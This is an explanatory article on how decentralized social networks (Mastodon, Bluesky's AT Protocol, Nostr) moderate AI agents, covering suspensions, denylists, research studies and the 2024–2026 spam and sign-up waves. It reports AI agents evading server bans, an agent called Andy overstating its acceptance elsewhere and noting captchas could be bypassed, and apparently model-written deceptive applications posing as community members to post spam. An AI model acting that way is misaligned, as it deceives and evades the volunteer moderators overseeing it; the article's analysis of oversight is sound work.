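# Moderating AI agents on social protocols with no central operator

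## What does it mean for a social network to have no central operator?

Mastodon, Bluesky and Nostr are social networks where people publish short posts, follow one another and reply, much as they do on X (formerly Twitter). X has a central operator, a single organization that can remove any account from the whole network. The other three are instead built on protocols, which are public rules for exchanging data. These rules let separate people and organizations each run part of the network, so nobody has to run all of it.

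Mastodon, first released in 2016, is the oldest. It is free software that anyone can install to run a small social site, and it exchanges posts with other sites through a protocol called ActivityPub. The independent sites that do this, many of them running Mastodon, make up the fediverse. The official Mastodon directory listed about 8,700 of them in May 2025, according to *Seeing the Politics of Decentralized Social Media Protocols* (Oshinowo, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which compares four such protocols, based partly on interviews with their developers. A programmer known as fiatjaf created Nostr in 2020, with early money from Jack Dorsey, a former head of Twitter. Bluesky's AT Protocol began with a research team inside Twitter that became a separate company and unveiled the network in 2022. The network had more than 25 million members by late 2024.

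On all of these networks, whoever runs each part has to deal with spam and abuse, and now also with AI agents. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with memory, tools and accounts, so that it acts over time without a person approving each step. X could remove an agent's account everywhere at once. On the other three networks, what anyone can do depends on how a post travels, so it helps to follow one post from its author, Ana, to a reader, Ben.

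### A post on the fediverse

Ana and Ben have accounts on different fediverse servers. Each server, also called an instance, has its own administrators and rules. Under the ActivityPub specification, which the web's main standards body published in draft (W3C, 2017), every account has an outbox for what it publishes and an inbox for what it receives. When Ana writes a post, it goes into her outbox. Her server stores it and delivers a copy to the inbox of everyone it is meant for, normally her followers. Before showing Ben the post, his server should check that the copy is genuine, for instance by fetching the original from Ana's server, because a stranger could send a message with her name on it.

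The administrators of Ana's server can delete the post or suspend her account. The administrators of Ben's server can refuse the copy, hide it, or defederate, which means they stop exchanging posts with Ana's server altogether. According to the Mastodon documentation, a moderator on one server cannot affect a user on another, only the local copy of that user's account and posts.

Users also can't be sure that a post they delete is gone from every server. Each receiving server keeps its own copy, so when Ana deletes her post, her server has to send the others a Delete message. *The Delete Activity And It's Misconceptions*, a post on a forum for ActivityPub developers, describes this message as an instruction to clear a cache. A server whose software ignores the message still has the post.

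### A post on the AT Protocol

The AT Protocol splits the work of a single fediverse server among several services. *Authenticated Transfer* (Newbold and Holmgren, 2025) describes the path a post takes through them. Ana's post goes first to her personal data server (PDS), which stores her account and posts, signs every change with a cryptographic key and broadcasts it. An AT relay receives updates from every PDS it knows of, checks each message, applies rate limits and sends everything valid onward in one combined stream. An AppView reads that stream, picks out what its app needs and assembles it into timelines, threads and reaction counts. Ben's app requests his timeline from the AppView.

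Labelers are services, separate from this pipeline, that publish signed labels such as "spam" or "graphic" on posts or accounts. Ben's app sends the AppView a list of the labelers he uses, and the AppView attaches their labels to the posts it returns. The app then hides each labeled post, covers it with a warning or shows it unchanged.

Each of these services gives someone a different power over Ana's post. Bryan Newbold, a protocol engineer at Bluesky, goes through them one at a time in *AT Moderation Architecture*.

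- Whoever runs Ana's PDS can take down her whole account, or one image or video, but has no tool for removing a single post. A public notice of an account takedown goes out, and the design calls on the other services to follow it.
- Whoever runs an AT relay can stop passing on her account, or cut off her entire PDS. Newbold reserves the second for a PDS dedicated to persistent abuse.
- Whoever runs an AppView can withhold one post, or everything she has published, from every app that relies on that AppView, whichever labelers the readers have chosen.
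- A labeler's staff can only publish labels. These have an effect where an app or an AppView acts on them.

An app's publisher decides which labelers apply by default and can make some compulsory. Bluesky's own app has the company's moderation service built in and lets users add other labelers.

Ana's identity is separate from her PDS. It is a permanent identifier that points to whichever PDS currently hosts her, so she can upload her data to a new one, change the pointer and keep her followers. The developer who writes as pfrazee explains that a PDS takedown affects an account in every app, but the account comes back once its owner has moved to a new PDS. Moving against the old host's wishes also requires a backup of the data and independent control of the identifier, which Newbold and Holmgren mention as optional precautions. Bluesky manages its users' keys by default, so someone who has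 taken neither precaution may be unable to move.

### A post on Nostr

Nostr has the fewest parts. An account there is just a key pair: a secret number used to sign posts and a public number that identifies the author. Ana's app generates the pair instantly, without anyone's approval, but nobody can restore the secret number if she loses it.

Under *NIP-01*, Nostr's core specification, a post contains the user's public key, the time, a number for the type of post, some tags and the text. The user's app computes a hash of all this, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the contents change, and signs the hash with the user's secret key. It then sends the signed post to several relays, which are servers that store and pass on posts. Each relay decides whether to accept the post and sends back its decision, usually with a reason. A relay may refuse a post because the user has posted too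 fast or because the people running the relay have banned the user. Some relays also require proof of work, a computation that is slow to do but quick to check.

Nostr relays do not pass posts to one another, so Ben's app has to query relays that hold Ana's posts. Under *NIP-65*, an optional addition to the protocol, Ana publishes a list of the relays she writes to, and Ben's app should look for her posts on those relays. The app checks Ana's signature on each post itself, so it does not have to trust the relay that supplied the post.

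A refusal therefore keeps the post off only that one relay. In *nostr*, the protocol's founding description, fiatjaf presents this as the purpose of the design. A user banned from one relay can publish through others and keep the same identity and followers. The same property makes it hard for Ana to remove a post if she changes her mind. She can send a deletion request, which relays should honor under *NIP-09*, but she cannot make every relay and app comply.

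Somebody can act on the post at every step, and in each case it can survive somewhere:

| Who acts | What they can do | Where the post can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Fediverse: administrators of Ana's server | Delete the post, suspend her account | Servers that ignore the Delete message |
| Fediverse: administrators of Ben's server | Refuse it, hide it, block Ana's server | All other servers |
| AT Protocol: Ana's PDS | Take down the account or a media file | A new PDS, if she can move |
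| AT Protocol: AT relay | Stop passing on the account or its PDS | The PDS itself, other AT relays |
| AT Protocol: AppView | Withhold the post or the account | Other AppViews |
| AT Protocol: labeler together with app | Hide the post or add a warning | Apps that do not use the labeler |
| Nostr: Nostr relay | Refuse or delete the post | Other Nostr relays |
| Nostr: Ben's app | Hide the post | All other apps |

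### A matter of degree

Some of these networks are closer to having a central operator than others. Oshinowo and colleagues suggest looking separately at who holds power over identity, curation (what people see) and infrastructure, since a protocol can spread out power over one of these and leave power over another concentrated.

Nostr has no central operator in any of the three senses. But people still tend to gather where others already are, and the authors name Damus, a popular Nostr app, as one of the points that become central in practice.

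The fediverse has thousands of local operators. Administrators hold the accounts, keys and posts of everyone on their server, which gives them roughly the power over their own users that X has over all of its users, but nobody has that power over the whole network. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Common Abuses on Mastodon* reports that Mastodon's founder says he has no platform-wide control. It adds that a person suspended from one server can easily set up an account on another.

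In principle, anyone may run any part of Bluesky, but one company still runs most of the network. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) described the company as operating the default PDSs and the default AT relay. A year later, Oshinowo and colleagues found that the company still typically ran the AT relay, because of the computing it takes, and that one main app dominated. An engineer at the company told them that if it went bad, "we'd hope" someone else could start another. Independent PDSs and alternative AppViews exist, and *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026) names two initiatives, Blacksky and Eurosky, that are working to let users carry on if the company turned against them. For now, a removal by Bluesky's staff comes close to what a central operator could do, except that the account's owner may be able to move elsewhere.

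The ease of starting again also makes these networks vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one party uses many false identities to gain influence meant for many people. A Nostr key pair is free to make, and an account elsewhere costs very little. Services called bridges also copy accounts and posts from one protocol to another, so a post deleted on a fediverse server may remain on Nostr as a copy.

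### What an AI agent is made of

Now suppose Ana is an AI agent. Only her account is visible on the network, and it is a small part of the agent.

An AI agent's model produces each next step. It may run on an AI company's computers or, if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), on anyone's. An ordinary program on a host machine, often a rented one, calls the model repeatedly, stores the agent's memory and carries out the actions the model selects. The program holds credentials, such as a Mastodon access token or a Nostr secret key, and perhaps logins for email and a payment service. The deployer, the person or company that set the agent running, pays for all this from a card, a company budget or a cryptocurrency wallet.

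Removing an agent's account takes away one credential but does not stop the program. Its next attempt to post fails, and what it does then depends on the instructions and tools its deployer gave it. It might report the failure and wait, sign up on another server, or turn to work unrelated to the social network. On Nostr, relay operators cannot take away even the credential, because the key pair still works on any other relay that accepts it. Stopping the program requires control over the host machine, the model, the money or the deployer, and a moderator normally has none of these.

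### Hiding posts and overseeing an agent

Moderation on these networks mainly serves readers. Newbold's list of goals for Bluesky's design includes a safe and well-moderated experience from the start and the freedom for adults to view filtered material. By that standard, a label that keeps spam out of Ben's timeline has worked, even if Ana keeps posting it all day. Newbold also lists one goal that concerns the actor, which is to keep the company's own infrastructure from becoming a haven for abusers, but this goal doesn't cover machines run by others.

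Oversight concerns what an agent does, and an agent can do a lot without an audience. The Mastodon documentation warns that, by default, a user whom a server has suspended can still view posts from that server. On the AT Protocol, anyone can fetch the complete public record of any account without permission. So an agent whose posts reach nobody could still collect what people write and use it elsewhere. Conversely, an agent with a known and attentive deployer may be under good oversight while all its posts stay visible.

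Oversight of an AI agent takes five functions together. Each comes with a plain test.

- Detect: can anyone tell that an AI agent, and not a person, runs the account?
- Attribute: can anyone trace the account to a deployer who will answer for it?
- Limit: can anyone reduce how many people the agent reaches, or how fast it acts?
- Stop: can anyone make the program cease to act, beyond making it vanish from one server or app?
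- Review: can a person harmed by a mistaken decision get someone to look at it again and reverse it?

A network's moderators can limit an account without knowing whether a person or a program runs it, because a rate limit works the same way on both. To stop the program itself, they need to identify its deployer and have them switch it off, unless somebody can cut off the machine, the model or the money. Review of moderation decisions matters most where detection is poor, because moderators will then sometimes mistake a person for an agent. That person could appeal to one company on X, but on Nostr they would have to appeal to each relay separately, and the relays' operators could reach different decisions.

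## What can a Mastodon server do about an AI agent, and how far does its decision reach?

A moderator on a Mastodon server can act against a single account or an entire other server, but either decision applies only on the moderator's own server. Even the rules of Mastodon GmbH, the German company that develops the software, cover only the two servers it runs, mastodon.social and mastodon.online (Kollmann, *Announcing new Terms of Service for our servers*, 2026).

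### Limiting or suspending one account

The mildest way to reduce an account's reach is to limit it. According to Mastodon's documentation, a limited account disappears from public view for everyone on the moderator's server except its followers. Other users there can still search for it, mention it or follow it, but they have to approve its follow requests, and the software filters out notifications from it by default. If an AI agent has been replying to strangers, a limit therefore keeps most of those replies from bothering them, while its followers can still read its posts. A limit applies only on the server that sets it, so even when an agent's own server limits it, users elsewhere see it as before unless their moderators limit it too.

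Moderators can also freeze an AI agent's account if it is on their own server. The owner can no longer log in or do anything with the account, but the agent's posts stay up as a record, and the moderator can undo the freeze at any time.

A suspension comes close to deletion. The profile, posts, uploads and followers vanish from public view, and the server keeps the data for 30 days in case the user can talk the administrators round. After that it erases everything. What happens elsewhere depends on where the account lives:

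- If the account is on the moderator's own server, it can no longer post to anyone. Mastodon's code also sends out an updated record of the account, so that other servers can learn of the suspension.
- If the account is on another server, it loses its follows of local users, and they stop seeing it, but it keeps posting to the rest of the network.

Erasing copies of an account on other servers is harder. Until recently, Mastodon servers had no reliable way to identify which other servers held a copy, so they sent the deletion message to every known server. Version 5.0 lets administrators keep a compact record of which servers have requested an account and send the message only to those (Mastodon, 2026).

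Mastodon emails users about decisions against them, and they can appeal once within 20 days. The server's moderators then approve or reject the appeal. In September 2026 jaz (2026), who helps run the server toot.wales, reported that a suspended AI agent had appealed, arguing that it had done none of the things the server's bot policy prohibited, such as mirroring content and automated hashtag posting. The agent also emailed the help line. A volunteer has to read each appeal, though an agent can write one with almost no effort.

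### The suspension of Andy

Andy is an AI agent built on Anthropic's model Claude. In 2026, mastodon.social suspended its account. *What Happened When mastodon.social Suspended My AI Agent Account* gives Andy's version of events.

The moderators said in their notice that mastodon.social does not host generative AI accounts. Mastodon's *Community Standards* similarly prohibit accounts that post mostly or only AI-generated content. The moderators could easily identify Andy as an AI agent because it had marked its account as a bot and had told another user that it kept memory files between sessions and had a person directing it. Andy wrote in its post that there was no appeal, although the standards mention an appeals process and the software offers one by default.

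Andy then says it still has accounts on seven other Mastodon servers, and that most of them are fine with its presence. Its own list supports much less than that:

| Servers | What Andy reports |
|---|---|
| toot.wales | Working; it posted and nobody asked questions |
| mstdn.social, toot.community, defcon.social | Registered, but a captcha stopped it from confirming its email address |
| mastodon.au, mastodon.cloud, mastodon.nu | Login disabled or credentials invalid; the accounts "may exist" |

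Only one of the seven was confirmed to work. The list contains no evidence that a moderator at any of them had reviewed Andy and decided to let it stay.

The suspension did not affect Andy's account on toot.wales. As long as the two servers exchange posts, Andy can still use that account to write to people on mastodon.social, unless moderators there suspend it separately.

Ordinary obstacles stopped Andy in more places than any rule about AI did. Mastodon makes new users confirm an email address, and a server can add a captcha, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. These checks stopped Andy on three servers, but they probably won't work for long, since a human helper or a captcha-solving service would get it through, according to Andy's post. Failed logins kept it out of three more servers, and may have been unrelated to its being an agent.

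Two of the servers on Andy's list have since changed their rules. By mid-September 2026 toot.wales was charging AI agents $100 to process an account and $10 per email, and requiring them to name a human owner. jaz posted a message from an agent called Arkady, which had signed up before reading the policy. Arkady said it could not meet the terms and asked for its account to be deleted. At mstdn.social, stux (2026) complained that agents were ignoring the server's ban and replaced the ban with similar fees in euros, doubled for any agent that ignored the new rule. Other servers are more welcoming. Hachyderm's *Account Types* lists bots among its "specialized" accounts, has rules for the kinds it recognizes and asks anyone with an unlisted kind to write in first.

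A rule like the one at toot.wales works if the agent reads it and complies, as Arkady eventually did. Otherwise, moderators have to find the account and remove it. To stay on the network, an agent needs only one server that accepts it or where nobody is paying attention.

### Blocking a whole server

Removing accounts one at a time doesn't work if another server keeps producing new ones, so Mastodon lets moderators apply the same measures to every account on a server, including accounts that don't exist yet. They can refuse the server's images and other media, limit it, or suspend it. Suspending a server is what most people mean by defederation. The moderator's server then stores only usernames from the suspended server, and all follows between the two disappear. Lifting the suspension does not restore those follows.

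A suspended server keeps running. Its users can still post to each other and to every server that hasn't blocked it. Like individually suspended users, they can also still read the blocking server's posts unless that server's administrators change the default setting.

Only someone with power over a server's machine or web address can take it offline. In November 2026 the FBI seized the domain of a server that ran Mastodon software and hosted explicit and potentially illegal content. The rest of the network had responded to the site before the seizure, according to *Statement on Recent FBI Domain Seizure of a Social Web Domain* (2026) by IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators. IFTAS also played a central part in the best-documented case of servers acting together.

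### The spam waves of 2024

In February 2024 spammers attacked the fediverse with a simple script that created accounts in bulk and used them to send unwanted messages in an endless loop. Servers with open sign-up were the easiest targets, especially abandoned ones, where nobody was around to close registration or delete the accounts. Administrators of other servers spent much of their effort blocking a growing number of servers, and they struggled to share advice widely without showing the spammers how to adapt. Mastodon responded with a feature that closes sign-up on servers that appear to have no active management.

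On October 8, 2024, the same script seemed to return. IFTAS's *Coordinated Community Response Mitigates Fediverse Spam Attack* (2024) traces the spam to an online argument between two parties, apparently young programmers in Japan, each trying to get the other into trouble. A bot opened accounts and posted repeatedly, mentioning ten users in each post. Hundreds of thousands of people received notifications, including some on Bluesky, where bridges had copied the posts. Most of the spam came from servers running Misskey, another fediverse platform, though Mastodon servers were also involved.

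This time, because the spam came from fewer than a hundred servers, the volunteers contacted those servers instead of trying to warn potentially 30,000 servers, relays, groups and bridges. They kept a shared spreadsheet of affected servers, looked up contact details and sent an alert in English, Japanese and Chinese. Within the hour, administrators began closing sign-up and deleting the spam accounts.

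After 24 hours only ten servers were still sending spam. IFTAS advised other servers to limit them, and volunteers complained to the companies hosting them, which dealt with several of them. That left six "ghost ships", servers with nobody in charge. IFTAS put these on its denylist, and servers using its FediCheck tool blocked them automatically. The volunteers had stopped almost all of the spam within 48 hours.

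The administrators of the source servers did most of the cleanup, since only they could delete the accounts. Blocking was for the six servers where nobody answered. The spam was obvious and came from few servers, which helped a great deal. An AI agent that writes a different message each time and keeps one account on each of many servers would be much harder to track in a spreadsheet.

Sign-up remains a weak point. Mastodon 5.0 begins to retire an account-creation API that legitimate apps had hardly used but attackers had recently abused.

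### Who compiles the shared denylists?

With denylists, administrators don't each have to find the same bad servers alone. Individuals, small teams and organizations such as IFTAS compile them. Fedi.Tips' *How to block (defederate) a server on Mastodon* explains that compilers typically start with some sort of vote among administrators they trust. A server needs many votes to get on a minimal list, but may need only a few to get on a broad one.

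Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, compared five widely used lists and interviewed 12 people, nearly all of them Mastodon moderators. The lists differed a good deal:

| Denylist | How a server gets onto it | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seirdy Tier-0 | At least 15 of 27 source lists include it | The compiler does not name the sources |
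| FediNuke | The compiler considers it among the worst on Tier-0 | Incomplete by design |
| Garden Fence | The server sunny.garden and others block it | Leans toward English-language sources |
| CARIAD (IFTAS) | 51% agreement among large servers, then manual review | Leans toward the view from richer countries |
| Do Not Interact (IFTAS) | IFTAS recommends blocking it outright | IFTAS does not disclose how it decides |

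To adopt a list, an administrator downloads a file, uploads it to Mastodon, removes any entries they disagree with and confirms. They have to repeat this whenever the list changes, unless they use a separate tool to keep it current. One moderator of a small server told the researchers they didn't have time to do it by hand.

Mastodon is now building subscriptions to shared denylists into its software. Mastodon's *Sovereign Tech Agency funding* (2026) announced a €614,000 agreement that pays for this and other work. Administrators will choose whether to apply a list automatically or review each change. The first part shipped in version 5.0 on December 2, 2026, but Mastodon (2026) describes it as experimental and expects to offer it to everyone in the next release. According to New Social's *Launch* (2026), people outside the fediverse who use the bridge Bridgy Fed from the AT Protocol side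 can now apply denylists too.

### What do the lists leave out?

Mastodon servers omit the reason for a block more often than any other information. Zhang and colleagues checked 1,807 servers with at least ten active users and found that only 364, about 20%, published the servers they block, and only 169 of those gave any reasons. About 45% of servers with 1,000 or more users published a list, compared with 14% of those with 10 to 24. Gehl's *Fediverse Blocklists* treats missing reasons as a problem with blocklists in general, because a list doesn't include the criteria used to make it. A list also doesn't show how bad a server is, because each server is either on it or not.

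The lists may also miss harms that administrators of the large servers don't notice. One interviewee said IFTAS had itself warned that CARIAD would not protect Black, Asian and trans communities, because it reflected the outlook of the biggest servers. A server can also be listed because administrators elsewhere misunderstood it. Another interviewee worried about servers being blocked merely for using a different language.

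The main gap for AI agents is that these lists identify servers, not individual accounts. Bots are a common reason for blocking, cited by 80 of the 169 servers that explained their blocks. But an administrator could not have used such a list to warn others about Andy without listing the whole of toot.wales.

### How do blocks affect the spread of information?

If thousands of administrators make their own decisions, connections between servers could constantly break and re-form. *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion* (Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this happens. The study combined a snapshot of follows between servers with daily records of blocks from August 2023 to July 2024, and kept the 5,413 servers that appeared in both.

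There were about 45,000 blocks on an average day. Over the year, 932 servers blocked others, and 4,848 were blocked. Across all pairs of servers, about 98.6% kept the same relationship (following, blocking or no link) from one day to the next.

That figure suggests more stability than the data can show, because the researchers had only one snapshot of follows and treated them as fixed. Most pairs also either had no link or followed each other. A separate analysis of the blocks alone is more convincing. Individual servers gained and lost blocks, but the overall distribution fitted a steady pattern in which a few servers attracted many blocks and most attracted few. This pattern was robust in the sense of being stable, but the study did not test what would happen if large servers shut down.

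The researchers then simulated how information spreads. They divided the servers into those that block others and those that are mostly blocked, and started a piece of information in one group. An informed server passed it to a neighbor in the same group with a fixed probability, but a server in the other group accepted it only once the informed share of its neighbors exceeded a threshold.

When the probability of passing information on was set to 1, information from the blocking group reached about 96% of that group, while information from the blocked group reached about 80% of its own. As the threshold rose, the route from the blocked group to the blocking group failed first. When the researchers replaced all blocks with open connections, information spread further and was less confined to the group where it began.

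Blocks seem to reduce the reach of blocked servers, but we can't estimate from the simulation how large the effect is in practice. The simulation assumes an extra threshold between groups, which builds in some of the separation that the study reports. It also turns every block into an open connection, which overstates how connected servers would be without blocks, since many servers block others they have never interacted with. Even without any blocks, information didn't spread easily between the groups, which the researchers attribute to the pattern of follows.

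An AI agent starts with the best chance of being heard if its account is on a well-connected server that blocks others. Losing that account reduces the agent's reach far more than losing one on a server that much of the network has already cut off.

### Does blocking a server punish bystanders?

People on a blocked server lose their contacts on the blocking server, often without being told why, even though most of them may have done nothing wrong.

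*The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw, 2024) measured how 214 defederations in 2021 and 2022 affected accounts that had previously replied to someone on the other side. There were 258 such accounts on blocked servers and 150 on blocking servers. The study matched each one with a similar account that no block had affected, and compared how the two groups changed over the 91 days before and after.

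On the blocked servers, a typical account went from 24.9 posts a week just before the block to 19.6 just after, compared with 22.8 for its matched account. Accounts on the blocking servers posted about as much as their matches. The researchers also scored the posts for toxicity with a machine-learning model and found no measurable effect on either side.

These results support the objection. The researchers selected accounts for having talked across the divide, not for misbehaving, so the drop in posting is partly a loss for ordinary users. The block also didn't improve anyone's behavior, so any benefit would have to come from what the blocking server's users no longer receive, which the study didn't measure. There is also little reason to expect an AI agent to react as these people did, since a person may lose interest when their audience shrinks but a program can keep posting on schedule.

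Follows lost to a wrongful block on Mastodon do not come back when the block ends, so some moderators underestimate the harm when they say mistakes are easy to fix. One told Zhang and colleagues that a wrongful block causes at most "some temporary loss of communication", because people can complain and the moderator can look into it. The moderator considered this far less risky than letting harassment through. Another moderator feared that groups of users would organize complaints against marginalized communities to get their servers blocked.

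Moderators can reserve blocks for servers whose administrators won't act. One interviewee did roughly this, blocking servers whose moderators did not respond to a problem or were themselves the problem. The volunteers did something similar in October 2024, when they contacted nearly a hundred servers and ended up with six on the denylist. An unattended server can still have innocent users, but probably fewer, and there is no administrator left to contact.

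Even acting on individual accounts can harm bystanders. In October 2026, spammers took over many accounts on the server TechHub. The administrators couldn't simply ban all the accounts because they belonged to legitimate users (Hof, 2026, *Fediverse Report*).

Moderators' concern for bystanders also protects agents on large servers. Two of the moderators Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted to block mastodon.social because they thought it was poorly moderated, but doing so would have cut their users off from a huge number of people. If a server like that chose to host AI agents, most other servers would probably have to deal with them one account at a time.

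## What happened when AI agents began applying for accounts?

Moderators would rather turn an AI agent away at sign-up than find and remove it later. On many Mastodon servers, the main check on new users is a short written application, which a moderator reads before letting the applicant in.

Servers had good reason to start asking for applications. In May 2023, spammers promoting cryptocurrency scams drove sign-ups on mastodon.social from about three a minute to 900, a programmer working on Mastodon told Krebs on Security (2023). The spammers used more than 1,500 internet addresses from 400 providers, and the Mastodon software had no way to detect them. After a later attack on small and abandoned servers, Mastodon's founder, Eugen Rochko, urged administrators to approve new accounts by hand and block disposable email addresses, according to TechRadar's *Mastodon is being hit with an increasing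 number of spam attacks*.

A spam program of that time could fill in a form thousands of times, but it couldn't write two sensible sentences giving a reason to join a particular community. Few spammers would pay a person to write them when the account might last a few hours and reach a few hundred people.

### How one application got through

Kyle Kingsbury helps run woof.group, a Mastodon server for about six hundred people in the queer leather community. Applicants have to write a sentence or two about themselves and their connection to that community. This requirement keeps out people who don't know what the server is for, and it shows that an applicant is willing to read instructions. It had also kept out all but a handful of spammers in almost six years.

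In July 2025 Kingsbury described an application from a user called mrfr. The applicant claimed to be a queer person with a long-standing interest in leather and kink, named some specific tastes and wrote about consent and safety. Kingsbury thought the application read slightly like language model output, but so did some applications from real people, so he approved it. A few hours later the account posted about graphene batteries, with a link to a company called Market Research Future.

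Other servers had also received applications from mrfr. On loud.computer, which had seven users, the applicant professed a love of experimental art and internet culture. On ni.hil.ist, the applicant instead professed a love of irony and existential reflection, and the moderators rejected the application.

Kingsbury strongly suspected, but couldn't prove, that the company or a contractor was using a language model to assess each server, write a fitting application and then post the spam. He called the company to ask, and hadn't heard back when he wrote. His main argument was that the effort made no sense for a person, because anyone who had studied these servers closely enough to write such applications would have noticed that they were tiny and well moderated. One account also presented a report on the interior design market as if it were decorating advice.

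Administrators saw the connection quickly because every account used the same name and linked to the same site. Kingsbury pointed out that spammers could easily fix both mistakes. He expected later bots to post believable personal updates, vouch for each other in conversation and contest moderators' decisions by email. He thought forums like his had perhaps five or ten years left.

He worries mainly that spammers can use a language model to write tailored applications with almost no effort, while moderators still need as long as ever to read each one. A spammer also loses little if most applications fail, but a moderator who wrongly rejects someone may cut that person off from the only community of its kind they can reach. Reading applications more suspiciously would turn away more real people along with the bots.

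### Sign-ups in the summer of 2026

By June 2026 this had become a common complaint. Hof's newsletter account, fediversereport, announced an issue on AI bots "overwhelming the signup application process" on fediverse servers, and asked how anyone could build a community without being able to tell a language model from a person. Readers suggested ideas including a web of trust, library cards and handwritten letters. One predicted, unhappily, that people who had just fought off identity checks for age would end up campaigning for identity checks to prove they were human.

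At the end of August, Michael Szell, who runs datasci.social, reported that attempted sign-ups there had risen by more than 1,000% within weeks, to over eleven times the earlier level, and attributed the rise to AI bots. Szell (2026) gave no starting figure, so on a small server there could still be few enough attempts for one person to read through in an evening.

A week later, a suspended agent at toot.wales appealed and then emailed the help line. Kingsbury had predicted about fourteen months earlier that bots would do this, but he had been thinking of spammers. The agent that jaz dealt with was apparently seeking an account for its own use.

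In mid-September the moderator of another server, wandering.shop, heard about another wave of sign-up spam on other servers. The moderator looked into it and found an article about iLands, whose AI agents had been sending people unsolicited email (proprietor, 2026).

Then on September 21 the administrator of the Italian server mastodon.uno, who posts as mastodon admin (2026), warned that an AI bot attack on the fediverse was continuing. Some of the better-equipped Mastodon servers had overcome it, but another Italian server, poliverso.org, had gone offline several times in a few days. The administrator asked users to be patient and to donate to their servers, but didn't say in the warning what the bots were doing. They may have been applying for accounts, but programs that load pages in bulk can also take a small server offline.

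None of these administrators linked their incident to the others. The evidence that AI agents were involved also varies. At toot.wales, jaz had the agent's own arguments to go on, but for datasci.social and the Italian servers, the only evidence is the administrator's judgment that the bots were AI.

### Boom Protocol

The largest of the 2026 waves, as far as anyone can tell, was named after a label that appeared with the registrations, "BoomProtocolProbe". IFTAS's *"Boom Protocol" Spam* (2026), published on September 11, collected advice from administrators dealing with it.

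The accounts were easy to recognize at first because their names contained "bp" followed by a string of hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). Jerry, an administrator at hear-me.social, set his server to require approval for any name containing "bp" and rejected dozens by hand. He then used Cloudflare, a service that filters traffic before it reaches a website, to block the applications automatically. His new rule refused any request from aiohttp, a common Python tool for contacting websites, to the part of Mastodon where apps get permission to use an account. On September 10 it blocked 59 attempts in about eight hours.

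That is one server's count, and IFTAS gives no total for the network. *購読スパムとかフォローだけスパムとか* (Spiegel, 2026) quotes in full a notice in which Mastodon's engineers described the spam as spreading throughout the fediverse. About seven attempts an hour is still far fewer than the 900 a minute that mastodon.social saw in 2023. The effect depends on how many servers received attempts at a similar rate and how many of those had a volunteer reading each application.

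Other administrators found fixes. One shared a database rule that worked on Mastodon and on PeerTube, a video platform in the fediverse. Another had a fix that took two minutes, but would only share it privately so that the spammer couldn't read it. The secrecy was sensible because the method of attack changed several times within days and, according to IFTAS, "each mitigation is quickly overcome". IFTAS asked administrators to keep the details to private groups and email, in case the person responsible was following the public discussion. The same problem had come up in the 2024 attacks.

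IFTAS doesn't say who was responsible or what the accounts were for. It lists the episode on its home page under generative AI agents creating accounts in bulk, but the published evidence doesn't settle whether agents were involved. An ordinary script could also produce names from a formula and send requests with a standard Python tool. The quick changes of approach could have come from an agent working around obstacles by itself or from a programmer watching the results and editing the script.

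Whatever was behind Boom Protocol, its registrations could do damage through sheer number, even if none were approved. They were crude, unlike the few mrfr applications, which were good enough to fool a careful reader. Spiegel, who runs a small personal server in Japan, explains that requiring approval had been the recommended stopgap since 2024, but spam applications were now burying the genuine ones in the approval queues.

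Mastodon's engineers warned in September that a proper remedy would probably require deep changes to sign-up, which could break it in existing apps. Version 5.0 makes such a change by introducing a method in which an app sends the newcomer through the server's own authorization page, where the server can present its checks. Mastodon is retiring the old method but doesn't say which attacks prompted the decision. It is too early to know how much the change helps, because the new version has only just come out and the old method still works for now. The inconvenience to newcomers seems small. They may have to leave the app briefly, and the app may have to wait while they confirm their email address.

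### Who reads the applications?

Most of the people who deal with all this are unpaid. IFTAS published its 2026 Social Web Operations Report on October 15, based on a survey of more than 400 servers that hold about a third of all known fediverse accounts. According to Hof's summary, the report identifies automated spam campaigns and generative AI agents as the main challenges for moderators.

| What the servers and their staff reported | Figure |
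|---|---|
| Servers running at a loss each month, among those that gave figures | 65% |
| Their combined monthly costs and revenue | €85,000 and €37,000 |
| Servers with more than ten accounts whose moderators are all volunteers | 58% |
| Respondents who had felt close to burnout in the past year | 27% |
| Respondents who were burnt out, or had been in the past year | 14% |
| Respondents who want to hand bot and spam defense to a shared service | 60% |
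| Respondents who want to give trusted people from other servers some moderator access | 67% |

AI agents probably aren't the cause of most of this. The burnout question covered community responsibilities in general, including abuse reports, legal worries and keeping the machines running. Struggling moderators may also have been more likely to fill in the survey. Still, these servers have little spare capacity. They cover less than half their costs, and about four in ten respondents had burned out or come close to it, so any defense that needs more volunteer hours has to get them from this same group.

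### Banning bots in the rules

After the surge at datasci.social, Szell added a rule that only humans may use the server. He wrote of the bots, "They won't care, but it's now explicit."

A rule like this doesn't stop an applicant that lies, but it gives moderators a clear reason to remove an agent that has identified itself. An agent that reads the rules might also leave on its own, as Arkady did at toot.wales.

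The rule does not harm honest newcomers until a moderator tries to enforce it by guessing who breaks it. When Kingsbury told the story of mrfr, one reader suggested looking for the habits of machine prose, but warned that some people use a language model just to tidy their grammar. Kingsbury replied that schools teach dashes, parallel sentences and lists of three. People writing in a second language seem especially likely to be wrongly suspected, since they have the most reason to ask a model for help and may then sound like one.

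A "human-only" server could reasonably ban AI members and still use software to help with moderation. Matias (2026), who researches online communities, notes that many people have been asking about human-only spaces, and that automation is important for sparing moderators some of the harm of looking at disturbing material.

### Approving every new user

The moderator of wandering.shop says manual approval spared the server the September wave, and describes the policy as making new friends "just knock first". In late October the server's proprietor urged other moderators to adopt moderated sign-ups, better shared tools and real enforcement of basic rules. The appeal makes sense because an agent that gets onto a careless server can still write to people on servers that vet their sign-ups.

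One server's good experience is weak evidence, since the spammers may not have tried hard there. Woof.group had almost six good years with the same method before mrfr. Approval probably still stops most bulk registrations, as long as someone has time to review the applications. It does much less against an applicant that can use the server's description to write a convincing application.

Kingsbury considered interviewing applicants, but volunteers don't have the time, and he expected that software would eventually fake interviews as well. Some online communities have gone further in checking who people are. Matias describes Black communities that asked people to send photos of their skin or apply as allies, and says reviewing the applications took a lot of time and energy.

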